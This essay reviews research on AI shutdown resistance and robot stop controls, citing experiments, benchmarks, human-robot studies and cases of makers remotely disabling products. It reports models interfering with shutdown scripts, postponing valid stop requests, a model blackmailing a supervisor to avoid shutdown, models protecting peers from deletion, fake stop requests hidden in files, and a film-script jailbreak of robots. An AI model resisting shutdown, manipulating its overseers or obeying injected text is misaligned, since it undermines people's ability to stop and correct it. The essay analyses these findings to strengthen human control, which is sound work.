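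Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment points more to accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, than to a model with its own agenda. The researchers don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, and they don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

According to Live Science, Palisade's researchers accept that ambiguity plays a part but say it can't be the whole explanation. They have a point, since an order to allow the shutdown even if the task is unfinished is easy to understand, and Grok 4 mostly disobeyed it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's, which it takes as a sign of how sensitive the models are to wording.

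A small replication supports both sets of measurements. In a one-week project published by the training organization BlueDot, a participant ran o4-mini 100 times with the original instruction in the system prompt. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in the original study, a difference that chance could explain. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs, though a true rate of up to about 3 per cent could still produce that result. The participant changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so the project doesn't show which change mattered.

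The two groups disagree less about the cause than the headlines suggest. Schlatter and colleagues already attribute the resistance to incomplete tasks in their paper's title, and neither group claims to have found a will to survive. The remaining dispute is over how much the effect of clear wording proves. If a better instruction ends the resistance, the model may have misunderstood the earlier one, or it may have understood it but given the task more weight until a stronger instruction outweighed it.

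A reader made a similar objection in the discussion under Google DeepMind's post. He argued that the model recognizes that staying on is useful for its task, as the theory of shutdown incentives predicts for almost any goal, and that explicit instructions only override this reasoning for now. One of the investigators replied that reasoning from a particular assigned task explains all the data, so there is no need to assume that the model also learned a general tendency to stay on in training. The narrower explanation is not very comforting for a robot owner, because a home robot nearly always has an assigned task.

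### Newer models

The models in these studies date from 2025. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven later ones. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, cut each one short, inserted a request to stop and asked a model for the next step. The six kinds of request included a plain "stop now", an emergency halt from a manager and a notice that the task had been cancelled. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator.

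The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

In a separate run, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid false stop requests in files and data that the agent had to read. The correct response to these requests was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

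| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

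If a model cannot check who sent a request to stop, being wary of fake requests also makes it wary of genuine ones from its operator. Fable 5 was almost never fooled by fake requests but ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both. A robot's camera can pick up text on a poster or a parcel, so a robot whose planner behaves like Gemini 3.1 Pro might halt because of that text.

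On SWE-chat, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. In one case, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. It also treated a budget warning that ended with an order to stop as a reason to hurry.

Some failures were not resistance. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures that the researchers could classify by reason, the model agreed to stop but then chose the action for postponing. About half of the SWE-bench failures came with no stated reason. When there was no signature check, 77 per cent of the failures on the two benchmarks consisted of the model continuing its work without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

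Grok 4's 93 per cent and Grok 4.6's 0.4 per cent come from tests that measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the problem is nearly solved. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a shutdown mechanism they could interfere with. Biyani and colleagues recorded only the model's reply to a shutdown request and blocked any further work. They point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score on their test.

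The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. Other language models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average probability was at least 0.94 for the two benchmarks, 0.79 for SWE-chat and 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore the better guide to ordinary use. Four of the seven models had no failures in SWE-chat, and Qwen failed in 6.1 per cent of cases.

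Small percentages matter more for a robot than for a programming assistant. A family that tells its robot to stop five times a day gives about 1,800 such orders a year. Nobody has tested whether these rates carry over to the home, but if they did, the robot would ignore five or six of those orders at GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.3 per cent and more than 200 at Qwen's 11.7 per cent.

### When a shutdown is only a threat

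A model that expects to be shut down might do something harmful without touching its off switch. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for such actions with a test called IMPRESS. They placed 21 models in realistic work situations without malicious instructions, gave them tools, and had another language model look for harmful actions such as deception or leaking private data.

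In scenarios built around resisting a shutdown or a restriction, the models took a harmful action in 15.8 per cent of cases, though this is not the rate at which they resisted being shut down. The average for all five motives in the test was higher, at 20.9 per cent, and the figure was 26.0 per cent in scenarios that tempted the model to save effort by taking a shortcut. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower in the shutdown and restriction scenarios because safety training has concentrated on shutdowns.

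Blackmail occurred in only 0.3 per cent of cases. Thorstad recounts an earlier, much-publicized experiment from 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the scenarios in this line of research made harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal. A model may then take the harmful option because it is solving the problem it was set.

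### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a laundry robot keeps folding after its owner says "stop". It may have misinterpreted the order as being about the music. It may have understood the order but given finishing the laundry a higher priority. Or it may be acting to stay switched on even if no laundry is left, which is self-preservation in the strict sense. A single trial can't show which explanation is right, so experimenters need to compare trials in different situations.

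| Change to the situation | If it misread the order | If it is driven to finish the task | If it preserves itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order says clearly that stopping comes first | Stops | May carry on | May carry on |
| The order comes after the last shirt | Stops | Stops | May resist |
| The owner says she no longer needs the laundry | May carry on | Stops | May resist |
| The order means permanent replacement instead of a pause | No difference | No difference, if the same work is lost | Resists more |

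The existing results fit the first two explanations better than the third. Google DeepMind's three models all complied when the shutdown came after the task. In ShutdownMod, notices that the task was cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three collections. On SWE-chat, the failure rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain order to stop. A drive to finish the task would explain this, since a cancelled task no longer needs finishing, but a cancellation is also harder to misread.

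The replacement test might have missed a weak preference for survival. Google DeepMind threatened to wipe the model only when it also gave the instructions that had already ended all resistance, and such a preference might show up only when the instructions leave some doubt. A better test would keep the unclear wording and compare a temporary pause with permanent replacement, with the same amount of work lost in both.

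*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes another test, in which Migliarini and colleagues checked models for inconsistency. They asked each model whether new software should replace old software, sometimes giving it the role of the old system and sometimes that of the proposed replacement. If a model invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would be the replacement, the task can't explain the difference.

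Researchers also need to know that their tests can detect self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. When another model brought up shutdown, they argued against it by citing lost context and unfinished work. A test that can't distinguish such a model from an ordinary one is of little use. These arguments alone don't prove self-preservation, because a conscientious assistant might also mention unfinished work. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a more helpful criterion, counting pleas, delays and attempts to secure backup copies as resistance, but not help with winding up or handing over the work.

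A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence of why it acts than its behavior when the situation changes. Biyani and colleagues warn that their labels for stated reasons do not establish a model's underlying motivation.

The remedy depends on why the robot keeps moving. Clearer instructions help if the model misread them, and may help if it is driven to finish its task, at least until it gets a task to which it gives more weight. They are a poor defence against a planner that acts to preserve itself. An owner who presses the stop button, though, can't tell these causes apart just by seeing the robot keep moving.

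### The same behaviour against a hardware cut-off

A software stop is unreliable in an emergency if the model interferes with shutdown in half of all trials, as the simulated dog did. Such interference matters far less if the robot has a button that cuts motor power through a circuit that software can't control.

The robot dog's model had time to act between seeing the button press and the shutdown, but a relay opens within a few hundredths of a second, usually before a language model can produce another command.

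This protection works only if the planner can neither alter nor reset the stop path. A red button does not guarantee this. In the robot-dog study, the model could interfere with what the button did, even though the button was large and clearly labelled.

In the opinion article *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) also calls for a physical emergency brake and other protections that don't depend on the AI being right, but for a different reason. He and his colleagues got AI-controlled robots to accept hazardous orders by presenting the orders as dialogue for a film script. An independent cut-off works whether the planner has been tricked or resists shutdown to finish its patrol.

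In a building with several robots, each needs its own stop path. Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026) reports on a study in which language models defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. According to Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, models have protected others from shutdown even without an explicit incentive. Nobody has shown this between robots, but it would be unwise to let a humanoid's planner decide whether to pass on an order to switch off a robot vacuum.

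Researchers don't yet know whether current models would try to keep people from pressing such a button. The robot-dog study reports what happened after a press, and ShutdownMod gave the models no way to prevent a request. Researchers could test this by wiring the dog's button to a separate circuit, telling the model that it can't interfere with that circuit, and recording where the dog walks before anyone reaches for the button. As with the laundry robot, they would need to compare these runs with runs in which the model expects no interruption.

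## When a robot may refuse an order or object to being stopped

A robot can disobey its owner by refusing to carry boiling soup past a toddler, or by continuing to fold laundry after she says "stop". Most people would welcome the refusal to carry the soup. If a robot may disobey to prevent harm, it might seem that it may sometimes keep moving after being told to stop, for the same reason.

If a robot refuses to act, its owner can still argue with it, do the task herself or switch it off, but if it refuses to stop, it goes on changing things while she tries to regain control. A mistaken refusal to act usually just leaves a task unfinished. The result can be worse, for instance if the robot won't fetch an inhaler, but someone else can still fetch it.

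### Five conditions for accepting an order

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an order. The table applies them to a household order and to an order to stop.

| Condition | "Carry this soup up to Grandad" | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it? | It has routines for pots and for stairs | It has a routine for halting |
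| Capacity: is it physically able to? | The pot is light enough and both hands work | It can halt, unless it is off balance |
| Priority and timing: can it do it right now? | It is ironing, so it puts the iron away first | It is ironing, so the order waits |
| Social role: is it obliged to obey this person? | The owner is asking, so it is | A visitor is asking, so it isn't |
| Permissibility: would obeying break a principle? | A toddler on the stairs could get scalded, so it refuses | Halting could make it drop something, so it refuses |

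The conditions work well in the soup example, where the robot mentions the toddler and the owner picks up the child or carries the pot herself. But when someone tries to stop the robot, the last three conditions each give it a reason to delay or refuse.

Briggs and Scheutz built part of this into the software of Nao, a small humanoid. Their central rule is

obl(*α*, *φ*) ∧ ¬per(*α*, ¬*φ*) ⇒ goal(*α*, *φ*),

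where *α* is the robot and *φ* is what the person wants done. The robot adopts the goal if its role obliges it to and nothing permits it not to. In the prototype, one thing gives that permission, which is that the action could possibly harm any agent. "Possibly" sets a low bar. With an order to act, a low bar makes the robot cautious, because it does nothing when in doubt. With a stop, the same bar keeps the robot moving when in doubt, since halting a moving machine could nearly always hurt someone.

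The robot itself counts as an agent under this rule. In the demonstration, a person told Nao to walk forward when it was standing at the edge of a drop. Nao replied that there was no support ahead, and when the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. Refusing protected the robot from a fall, which is reasonable for an expensive machine. But if the rule also covered shutdown, a robot could refuse to shut down whenever its planner classed being switched off as harm to the robot.

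The person then promised to catch Nao, and Nao walked when ordered again. Briggs and Scheutz don't describe any check that the person was close enough to catch it. Accepting such assurances makes a robot easier to work with but also easier to fool. In a home, for example, someone in a hurry could say he is holding the toddler's hand when he isn't.

The prototype also lets only an administrator give certain orders, such as erasing the robot's memory, while a supervisor can give the rest. If a maker also reserved the stop order for administrators, a visitor whose fingers were caught in the robot's elbow would have to call an administrator to stop it.

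These were proof-of-concept demonstrations, which the researchers planned to test on users next. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued that a robot must be able to reject orders that could harm people, and that the wording of the refusal matters. "There's a child on the stairs" is more useful than "I can't do that" because the owner learns why the robot refused and can act on it.

### What a guide dog disobeys

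Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an order to cross a road when a car is coming. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) takes this as a model for machines, building on five steps that she and Peter Stone proposed earlier. The robot keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, and works out the handler's current goal and plan for reaching it. It then checks whether the plan fits both goals. If it doesn't, the robot proposes another plan, asks a question or, if necessary, overrides the order.

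The steps let a robot object before anything dangerous happens. In Mirsky's example, the next turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing that the handler can't manage. A guide robot that recognizes the handler's plan can suggest another route at the turn, and he still reaches his destination.

Her scale of autonomy gives an example of disobedience at each level. The last column is not part of her scale.

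| Level of autonomy | Example of disobedience | Effect on the machine's activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience | Halts |
| 1: support | A grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction | Acts |
| 2: occasional | A robot vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in its path | Halts |
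| 3: limited | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing because it detects unexpected bleeding | Halts |
| 4: full, within constraints | A warehouse robot goes through a restricted zone in an emergency | Keeps moving |
| 5: full | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its mission | Acts |

Among machines that move, disobedience up to level 3 mostly means halting, which a stop button would also have achieved. At level 4, the robot breaks a limit that people have set and may well have to keep moving against their wishes. Mirsky considers such disobedience uncommon in current systems because it requires deliberation that was not technically possible when she wrote. The robot dog that interfered with its own shutdown suggests that a machine can disobey at this level without deliberating well.

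A guide dog also sometimes takes control by pulling its handler away from an obstacle. If the handler says "halt" in the middle of a road because he hasn't heard a car coming, the dog's reason for refusing to step into the road also seems to justify pulling him out of it. This is the strongest case for refusing to stop, but it depends on the handler being able to let go of the harness, and someone whose arm is held by a 30 kg humanoid may not be able to get free.

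Mirsky wants researchers to begin with settings where the robot and the people fully share their aims, and to define clearly where the robot may act on its own. She also wants human designers to keep ultimate control. That doesn't guarantee that the person in the room can stop the robot, because designers set the thresholds for disobedience but don't control each robot while it is in use. She warns that someone could exploit a robot's ability to disobey to bypass its safeguards, so that ability needs its own protection.

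*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models refusal as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. *When Robots Say No* (2025) introduces a benchmark for ethical disobedience.

### When obeying every order serves a person worse

Suppose an owner orders a robot to run one of two washing programmes 100 times. The right programme is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4, and she orders the right one 80 times. A robot that always obeys gives her an average value of 8.8 per wash. A robot that has learned her preferences perfectly gives her 10, but it has to disobey her 20 mistaken orders.

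In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this difference of 1.2 the autonomy advantage. In their setup, a person who knows what she wants gives an order at each step. The robot infers her preferences from her orders and decides whether to obey. If its model of her is right, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if she never gives a poor order.

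When people give worse orders, the robot eventually gains a larger advantage, but this takes longer because those orders reveal less about what people want.

The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a robot vacuum's model includes only cleanliness and speed, and assumes that people want more of both. The owner says "stop" because the noise has woken the baby. No weighting of cleanliness and speed makes stopping the best choice, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and keeps cleaning. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never follows an order that no preference in its model could justify.

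In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still had an advantage over robots that simply obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot a model with too many features rather than too few.

They also describe a way to check whether the robot's model is missing a feature. The robot obeys its owner's first ten orders regardless, and works out whether it would have followed each one if it had been the first. If it would have refused too many of them, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. This check could reveal that the model ignores noise, if noise affects many of the owner's orders, but it is less likely to reveal that the model ignores smoke, which she may not mention in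 her first ten orders.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. In their example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In refusing the child, the car declines to take an action that would put her in charge of a moving vehicle. It doesn't follow that the car may ignore her if she presses a button that brings it safely to a halt.

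### Four hard cases

"Stop moving" is a different order from "let go" or "switch off", and some hard cases become easier when the robot treats them separately.

Suppose a robot is lifting a patient from her bed into a wheelchair when a nurse orders it to stop. If the motors lose power and nothing holds the arms, the patient falls. Lowering her 40 cm into the wheelchair at 10 cm/s takes four seconds and leaves her in a safer position. But the nurse may have seen that the wheelchair's brakes are off, in which case the robot should lower the patient onto the bed. If the patient's hand is caught between the robot and the bed rail, lowering her in either direction may crush it. The best first response is to halt and hold her, provided that the arms can do so reliably, and let the nurse choose the next movement. Hanging in mid-air is unpleasant for the patient, so the nurse needs a control that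 works within seconds.

In another home, a robot is washing a man with dementia, who tells it to stop because he no longer recognizes it. By Milli and colleagues' reasoning, a person who often gives poor orders has the most to gain in the long run from a robot that overrules him. But he may be the only one who can feel that the water is too hot, and even if the water is fine, he has a claim not to be handled against his will. If the robot stops, the wash is left unfinished, but it can call a carer. If he says "let go" while the robot is holding him upright, he is ordering it to act, and it may refuse to release him as long as it otherwise stays still. But holding a frightened man this way restrains him, so someone has to come quickly.

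A child's stop order is easier to deal with. If a five-year-old halts the robot thirty times in an afternoon, some ironing doesn't get done and her parents get annoyed, but an adult can restart it each time. Stopping a robot that is carrying soup down the stairs is equally dangerous whether a child or an adult presses the button. The robot's load and posture should determine how it stops, regardless of the person's age.

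The hardest case involves a woman leaving a violent partner. Her robot has called the police and is carrying her bags to the car when her partner presses its stop button. A robot that judged correctly would keep going. But the robot has seen only one argument and knows little about the couple's history, so he might convince it that she is attacking him. A robot willing to overrule an abuser would then ignore her when she tried to stop it.

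The designer can help a little by letting an emergency call continue after a stop, because a call doesn't use the motors. But an abuser could use the same function to listen in on a woman who believes the robot is off, so she also needs a switch that turns everything off. Obeying the stop still fails her in this case, because the robot leaves her bags in the hall. The main argument for accepting this is that a robot able to push past him could also push past her.

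### Three ways to respond to a stop order

A robot could stop immediately, no matter who gives the order. Engineers can test this thoroughly, and it works even if the robot has misunderstood its surroundings. The person pressing the button doesn't have to explain what she has seen. Perez makes a similar point about the escalator button, which takes no expertise or permission to use. The objection is that an immediate stop can itself cause injury, for example when a robot is lifting a patient and its arms can't hold her in mid-air.

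A short sequence fixed in advance deals with many such cases. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown, the kind used in a process plant, unlike the simple stop of an escalator. For a lifting robot, designers and nurses can agree on the sequence, test it with weighted dummies and set a time limit that the robot's planner can't change. However, the designers won't foresee everything, and a sequence that lowers a patient safely can also crush a trapped hand. A second press of the stop button should therefore freeze the robot at any point in the sequence.

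The advantage of letting the robot judge is that it could tell these situations apart. It may have information that the person lacks, such as the load on its arms or a car approaching from behind her. A robot with perfect judgment would never do worse than a fixed rule, and could sometimes save someone who would die under the rule.

A robot can make mistakes, and it is likely to make them when people want to stop it. Suppose people give 1,000 stop orders, of which 900 are right and 100 would do more harm than good. A robot that judges correctly nine times in ten overrules 90 of the harmful orders, but also 90 of the right ones. If overruling a right order is as bad as obeying a harmful one, this robot does no better than one that always obeys.

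That calculation assumes the robot's errors are spread evenly across orders. Suppose instead that 100 of the 900 right orders come from people who have noticed the robot's own mistake, such as a hand it hasn't detected on the bed rail. The robot would judge those orders using the same faulty information. If it overrules half of them, and still a tenth of the other 800, it ignores 130 orders it should have obeyed and 90 it was right to ignore. The numbers are invented, and a robot with excellent perception and very careless users could prevent more mistakes than it causes. But the owner can't check in advance which kind she has, and finds out only when it ignores an order it should have obeyed.

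The fixed sequence, with a second press that freezes the robot, seems the best of these options for a home or hospital. The robot can still use its judgement to choose beforehand among approved sequences, as with the hot iron, and to warn the person aloud while it stops. The case for refusing orders supports giving a robot some control over how it stops, but offers little support for letting it decide whether to stop.

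### People who leave the robot on

A stop button is also useless if the person in front of it doesn't want to press it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested this with 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and stuck to the task with the others. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled it.

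At the end of the experiment, a voice from a loudspeaker told the participants that they could switch off the robot if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 (30 per cent) left it on, compared with one of the 42 (2 per cent) who heard no plea. With so few people, the true rate after a plea could be anywhere from about 19 to 45 per cent.

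The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reports that about a quarter of the 21 people who met the chatty robot gave in to its plea. This implies that about eight of the 22 who met the businesslike one did so. The difference is too small to show that either manner works better.

Participants who did switch the robot off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. The longest average, 14.4 seconds, came from people who heard the plea after a purely businesslike session. Horstmann and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that people need time to make sense of a sudden outburst from a machine-like robot. They started timing only when the plea ended, so the plea itself adds to the delay. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel more than five metres in the extra 5.3 seconds alone.

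The 30 per cent is a poor estimate of how many people would leave a robot on if it were hurting someone, because nobody in the experiment was in danger and the announcement offered a choice. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it, six didn't want to act against its will, and three said they had been free to choose.

A less noticed result is that many people had trouble switching the robot off with its button. Pressing Nao's button briefly produces a status report, and users have to hold it to shut the robot down. The experimenter had explained this before the session, yet only 36 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off succeeded on the first attempt, and eight needed between four and seven attempts. A button that does one thing when pressed and another when held is a bad stop control, whether or not the robot objects to being switched off.

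In an earlier experiment, people hesitated to switch off a robot, but none refused. For *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues recruited 49 people to play the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat, a 38 cm tabletop robot with an expressive face. The robot gave either clever or poor suggestions and was either agreeable or pushy. After eight minutes, the experimenter told the participant to switch it off with a dial. Participants had read beforehand that this would erase its memory and personality forever.

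The robot begged to stay on in every condition, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial. All 38 participants with usable results switched it off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when the robot was clever and agreeable, 17.7 when it was agreeable but played poorly, 15.3 when it was clever but pushy, and 11.8 when it was neither clever nor agreeable.

The groups had only 8 to 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care in interpreting the results. Every robot begged, so the study can't show what effect begging had. The times aren't directly comparable with Horstmann's because they run from the instruction until the dial was fully off, which includes the begging.

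Bartneck's participants may all have complied because they were instructed to, whereas Horstmann's were offered a choice. In another experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, an experimenter urged participants to give a robot what they believed was the strongest electric shock. All of them obeyed, although many felt uncomfortable. In an emergency, a bystander shouting "switch it off!" might therefore overcome the effect of a robot's plea.

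Neither switching-off experiment seems to have been directly replicated, but later studies have found similar results. *It was Tragic* (2025) summarizes 2024 work by Őrsi and colleagues, in which people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to grant a robot's request not to be turned off. Similarly, Horstmann and colleagues had found that a plea did not affect how long people with very negative attitudes hesitated. The people most likely to buy a home robot may therefore also be the most likely to grant such a request.

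*It was Tragic* also reports that people interpreted a robot's standard turn-off movement very negatively. The robot slumps when all its motors lose power at once, and an owner who has seen this may hesitate to turn it off again. A gentler, controlled stop might reduce both this reluctance and the risk of a fall, though nobody seems to have tested that.

### Whether designers may let a robot plead

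A robot's plea to stay on can weaken a stop control by reducing people's readiness to use it, which Clark calls propensity. In Horstmann's experiment, the share of people who tried to switch Nao off fell from 98 to 70 per cent when it pleaded, though the switch stayed the same. Soares and colleagues' conditions for a corrigible system rule out manipulating the people who might shut it down, which a robot does if it claims a fear it doesn't have in order to stay on.

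The manipulator may be the robot's designer rather than the robot. In both experiments, researchers chose what the robot would say, so its words reflected no aim of its own. A company paid for each hour of use would have a motive to write similar lines. A planner built on a language model could also produce them without anyone scripting them, because the stories in its training text often include people begging for their lives.

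Some owners might still want a robot that pleads to stay on. A child may enjoy a toy that asks for five more minutes, and a theatre company may need a robot that begs on stage. These uses seem harmless if the machine is too small to hurt anyone and the audience knows the plea is an act. But a child who learns from her toy that robots mind being switched off may hesitate to switch off a larger one.

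A ban on all objections would go too far, because a robot may have information the person needs. For example, if the robot says "I'm holding your father," the person can choose a stop that won't drop him. A workable rule would let the robot briefly state a fact about people's safety, once, while the stop is already under way. The robot could not express fear, appeal to friendship, or make the stop wait for an answer. Because a false warning would be as persuasive as a plea, the safest messages report readings from sensors outside the planner, such as the load on the arms.

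Bartneck and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson for design, that robots should be clever and agreeable so that people perceive them as alive. That may be good advice for a companion robot, but in their data the clever, agreeable robot stayed on almost three times as long as the one that was neither.

### Whether a robot's own interests could count

The pleas in these experiments are no evidence that the robots had interests. People felt sorry for a Nao robot that spoke scripted lines and had an operator in the next room. A future robot might have experiences that matter morally, but its pleas would be weak evidence of them, because a robot without experiences could say the same words.

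This is an old question in the field. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) notes that Bartneck and colleagues raised the idea that switching off a robot might be murder. Their example was the astronaut who disconnects the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and they left open whether he was killing HAL or doing maintenance.

If a home robot did have interests, an ordinary stop would probably harm them little. Its memory survives and someone can start it again, so being stopped is closer to sleep than to death. Permanently erasing its memory, as Bartneck's participants believed they were doing, would be much more serious. An owner could respect the robot's interest in survival by keeping a backup, without leaving the robot running.

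Even if a robot had interests, they wouldn't give it a right to finish what it was doing. If a man is crushing someone's hand, bystanders may pull him off without first working out whether he meant to do it, even though he has interests and full legal rights. The same would be true of a robot with feelings, at least if stopping it did it no lasting damage.

People could take a robot's interests into account in decisions they make without time pressure, such as whether to erase it, how often to restart it for convenience, and whether to build robots like it at all. Someone other than the robot would have to represent those interests, because a planner allowed to weigh its own survival against a stop order has a reason to overestimate the value of its survival.

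## Who may stop a robot, and what law and standards require

Suppose a hospital rents a robotic linen cart, and it stops across the doorway of a ward. A visitor wants it moved, and a nurse wants the linen it is carrying. An employee of the manufacturer, watching by camera, wants to keep it still while he investigates a fault. The manufacturer's accounts department wants to switch it off because the rent is late. If another cart of the same model ran into a patient last week, a government agency may want to halt them all.

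Any of these people might be able to stop the cart, but that doesn't mean they have the right to. Perez makes this distinction about companies that block unwanted software from their websites, where having a technical barrier doesn't give a company the legal right to use it. Similarly, being able to reach every robot it has sold doesn't give a maker the legal right to stop them.

It helps to treat halting a robot and disabling it as separate powers. If the visitor halts the cart for no good reason, the sheets arrive late, but if the maker disables it, the hospital loses the cart and probably nobody in the building can restart it. So it makes sense to let almost anyone halt a robot and very few people disable one. Nobody at a distance should be able to cancel a stop made on the spot, however good their camera, because the visitor's foot may be under a wheel when she presses the button.

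### Makers that disabled robots they had sold

In 2025 the engineer Harishankar Narayanan said he had blocked his iLife A11 robot vacuum from sending usage data to its maker. He left the connection for updates open, but the robot stopped working a few days later, according to Polskie Radio's *Chinese robot vacuum bricked after blocking data, engineer says in privacy row*. It worked at the service centre, then failed again at home. When the warranty ran out, he took the robot apart and found a "kill" command in its logs, recorded at the moment it had stopped. He reversed the command and the robot ran again.

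Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to nuke smart vacuum* attributes the odd behaviour at the service centre to technicians there resetting the software, which removed the command, and connecting the robot to a network that blocked nothing. According to 80 Level's *Programmer discovers his smart vacuum was spying on him*, either someone at the company or an automatic script disabled the robot.

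The evidence is Narayanan's own reading of the logs. If he read them correctly, a command switched the robot off, but the logs don't show that anyone decided to punish him for blocking the data. A script that disables any robot that stops reporting would produce the same log entry. Such a script would resemble a safety heartbeat, which halts a robot when nobody can supervise it and lets it resume once the link returns. But this robot was no danger to anyone, and it stayed off until someone reset it.

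The children's robot Moxie stopped because its maker, the American company Embodied, ran out of money. The $799 robot needed a constant connection to Embodied's servers, according to Gizmodo's *Moxie’s $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die*. When a funding round fell through in December 2024, the company announced that it was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days. Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* adds that buyers would get no refund, except perhaps those who had ordered in the last 30 days.

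Embodied then did more for its customers than it had to. Its letter to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, offered software that lets a family run the robot from a home computer. The company also kept its own servers running until the end of January at the latest. Owners had to install a final update and set up the new software themselves. Embodied had no support staff left and pointed them to a Reddit group. It also promised no further patches, so a Moxie run this way would keep any security flaw found later.

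Owners can protect themselves a little by unplugging the router before the return period ends and checking whether the robot and its stop button still work. If the maker is closing, they can also install its last update while the servers are still up. Narayanan got his vacuum running offline with his own hardware and scripts, which few people could do. In the European Union, a 2019 directive on the sale of goods makes the seller liable for at least two years if a connected product loses a digital service it was sold with. The buyer can then claim from the seller when the maker is bankrupt. Moxie's owners could not have used this law because Embodied sold the robot only in the United States.

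China has gone further in requiring notice to users with its 2026 measures on AI services that imitate human interaction. Providers must tell users before a service ends, as Perez describes, and plan in advance how to end it securely. Whether the measures would cover a robot like Moxie depends on how officials classify it.

A Moxie that stops working is sad but not dangerous. With a humanoid, the order in which a failing company turns things off would matter for safety. If the robot walks using its own computer but the app's stop command passes through the maker's server, the robot can still walk after the server closes, but the app can no longer stop it. Before closing the server, the maker should either move the stop command onto the home network or disable walking.

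### What was missing when nobody stopped an AI system

Perez's incident study gives some idea of whether people more often lack the means to stop a robot or the authority to do so. Of the 1,213 incidents he retained, 972 had no stop of any kind. The other 241 ended as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 |
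| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, in real time | 32 |

In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop would have been possible but nobody had set one up. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in 126. In cases of physical harm, technology was missing more often than authority, in 51 cases compared with 13.

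Only nine of the 51 cases involved robots, so the cases don't show that robots lack stop buttons. Eighteen involved chatbots and similar systems, including cases where someone was harmed after bad medical advice, and fifteen involved vehicles.

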